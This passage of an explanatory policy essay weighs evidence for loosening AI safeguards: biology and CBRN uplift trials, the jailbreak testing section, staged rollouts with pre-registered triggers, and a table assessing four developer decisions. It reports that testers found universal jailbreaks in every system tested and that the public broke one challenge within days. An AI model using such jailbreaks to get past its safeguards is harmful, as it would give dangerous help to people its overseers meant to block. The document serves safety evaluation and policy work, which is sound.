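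That figure may be too high for the whole group, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows that bad advice explains part of the result. Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and warns against relying on inexperience for protection.

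### Smaller trials and tests on paper

In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees tried a simpler task, getting bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Because trials large enough for firm statistics are so hard to run, the researchers think such studies should concentrate on how AI helps and where people get stuck.

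AI helps much more with work on paper or on a computer than with laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. AI multiplied their odds of writing feasible instructions by 4.7 (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of people could do it with the internet alone, about 54% could do it with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tests as those without. A developer that relied on such tests would probably overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory.

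AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and better performance. AISI has published too little about its studies to explain the difference.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test by Amazon researchers and outside specialists. Non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper, using either a model or a search engine. Some used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers had defined a material improvement in advance, and they confirmed one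 only for radiological weapons.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already dropped radiological weapons from the risks they track. The Amazon result doesn't prove either company wrong, because the scenarios required only 100 casualties, well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and other companies' models may give different help. But a developer that had dropped the category because no one had used its model for a radiological attack would have stopped tracking the only area where this test confirmed uplift.

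### How long a trial result stays valid

A trial tests particular models with particular users, and both change. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. Righetti proposes repeating such trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between.

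Six months also seems a reasonable limit on how long a developer should rely on one trial as its main reason for loosening a safeguard, and a much stronger model should end that period sooner. The 2025 result from Hong and colleagues is now more than a year old, and they warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent progress has been greatest on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk, so the models have probably changed in ways that affect this decision. The 2025 result could have supported lighter biology filters for novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't support them on Claude Fable 5.

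The internet-only result should stay useful longer because it doesn't depend on any AI model. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. With this baseline, a later trial that finds, say, 20% of novices finishing the same tasks with AI will be much easier to interpret.

Regular trials are inexpensive by the industry's standards. Righetti puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million and says skilled staff are harder to find than funding. Righetti limits the proposal to releases where the developer can still tighten safeguards after a bad result.

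### Attacking the loosened system

An uplift trial measures what a model can do for someone who gets its full help. If a developer plans to keep some safeguards, it also needs to know how hard they are to get past. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took them ten minutes in one biology test and more than seven hours in another, run six months later on a different system. They have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

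A developer can therefore require that skilled testers take at least as long to break the loosened system as they took before the change, but not that nobody ever breaks it. The test has to use the loosened system and the kind of request that the change affects, because AISI found that a model with strong protection against biological misuse may be easy to break in other areas. More capable models also weren't reliably harder to break.

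Even a good result in adversarial testing may not hold up once the public gets access. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days. Passing an adversarial test therefore mainly justifies moving on to a limited rollout, though failing one is a good reason not to loosen safeguards.

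### When the threat changes

A safeguard can become unnecessary because the world has changed. Once every user of a program has patched a flaw, hiding its details protects nobody. Vaccinating people against a particular virus could have a similar effect. AISI calls the time before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available an adaptation buffer, and thinks safeguards on the best models can lengthen it. If society uses that time to build other defences, a developer can loosen its safeguards once it has checked that those defences work. For example, a plan to screen orders for synthetic DNA doesn't justify dropping a filter until the screening catches dangerous orders.

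Developers more often argue that a release adds little marginal risk, or danger beyond what already exists, because similar help has become available elsewhere. In late 2025 AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so a developer may soon be able to make this argument about a particular ability.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how such evidence can fall short. Before releasing its model Beam, the company asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. The test involved no laboratory work, the sample was small, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Reflection acknowledges these limits but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Finding no clear difference between the models doesn't establish that, because both might help. Reflection would need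 to show that the plans made with both models were far from workable, or no better than plans made without AI. It says it is now running laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Loosening as a test

A developer can rarely collect all the evidence it wants before it loosens a safeguard, but it can design the change so that the first months provide more. Suppose a company tests a looser fraud filter for a hosted model on a random 2% of accounts for two months. With the old filter, it would expect about 10 serious cases among those accounts, and it considers 20 unacceptable.

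Before starting, the company records a prediction of about 10 cases and a plan to restore the filter if it finds 15. If cases occur independently, it has an 8% chance of finding 15 or more even though the change did no harm. If the true rate has doubled to 20, it has a 10% chance of finding fewer than 15 and keeping the looser rule. With a trigger of 13, the chance of missing a doubling falls to 4%, but the chance of a needless reversal rises to 21%. Someone who thinks safeguards should be harder to loosen than to tighten would choose 13. The company must also search for cases equally well throughout, or it could meet its prediction by searching less.

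A written prediction stops the company from deciding afterwards that 18 cases were about what it expected. It also makes an unexpected result more informative. For the 2025 trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because these predictions were on record, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers register uplift studies in advance, make them large enough to detect a real effect, and report the uncertainty.

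For a biological attack, the trigger has to be a sign that appears before the attack, such as testers finding a jailbreak in less than a set number of hours, or a new trial in which AI clearly helps novices. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one way to interpret such a trial. Its forecasters thought a fivefold uplift would go with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. A developer that accepted this could calculate which trial result would push its estimate above the break-even probability. The developer should also have the stricter filter ready, because good classifiers take months to build, as Righetti points out.

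The safeguard should be restored automatically once the trigger is reached, unless a named person gives written reasons not to restore it. A trigger that only starts a discussion may achieve little, as xAI's delay over Grok suggests.

Someone who doesn't gain from the looser rule should judge the result. Few companies have a suitable person inside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve companies no credit for involving internal auditors. The 2025 trial is a better example. An independent statistician assigned the participants to groups, and the researchers fixed their analysis before they learned who was in which group. However, the industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had one representative on the board that approved publication, though it had no control over the design. For a company's filter, the reviewer could be a government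 institute or an outside auditor with access to the logs and the right to publish a disagreement.

### Five questions about four decisions

A developer can check its evidence by asking five questions. Did enough people have a real opportunity to attempt the feared misuse? Would anyone have noticed it? How much of the clean record is due to the safeguard itself? Does the evidence apply to the model that will run under the looser rule? And can the developer notice and undo a mistake?

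The table applies these questions to OpenAI's image policy of March 2025, its removal of persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, its October 2025 plan to relax ChatGPT's mental-health rules, and Anthropic's narrower biology filter of August 2026. None of these decisions relied mainly on a clean record, and none had a record that could have justified the change. The image policy was the easiest to defend without such a record, since most mistakes would be visible and limited. The mental-health change most needed a planned test, because any harm would take time to appear. For the biology filter, the most useful missing evidence is a test in which the same people attack the old and new versions.

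| Question | Image policy | Persuasion category | Mental-health rules | Fable 5 biology filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Low for public figures, whom the older models blocked | Low for long political conversations | Very high, over a million people a week | Very low, because the first filter blocked almost all biology |
| Detection | Good for public images, poor for private ones | Poor, because effects on votes are hard to measure | Poor, because chats are private and causes unclear | Partial, through logs and flagged requests |
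| Safeguard's own effect | Large for public figures | Unknown | Unknown | Probably large, but the new filter's miss rate is unpublished |
| Carry-over | Weak, because the generator was new | Weak, because later models persuade better | Uncertain, because the new model had a warmer tone | Good for the same model, but each new one needs testing |
| Reversibility | The rule can return, but saved images remain | The category can return, but missed tests leave a gap | Quick to reverse, slow to notice | The filter can return, but answers remain |
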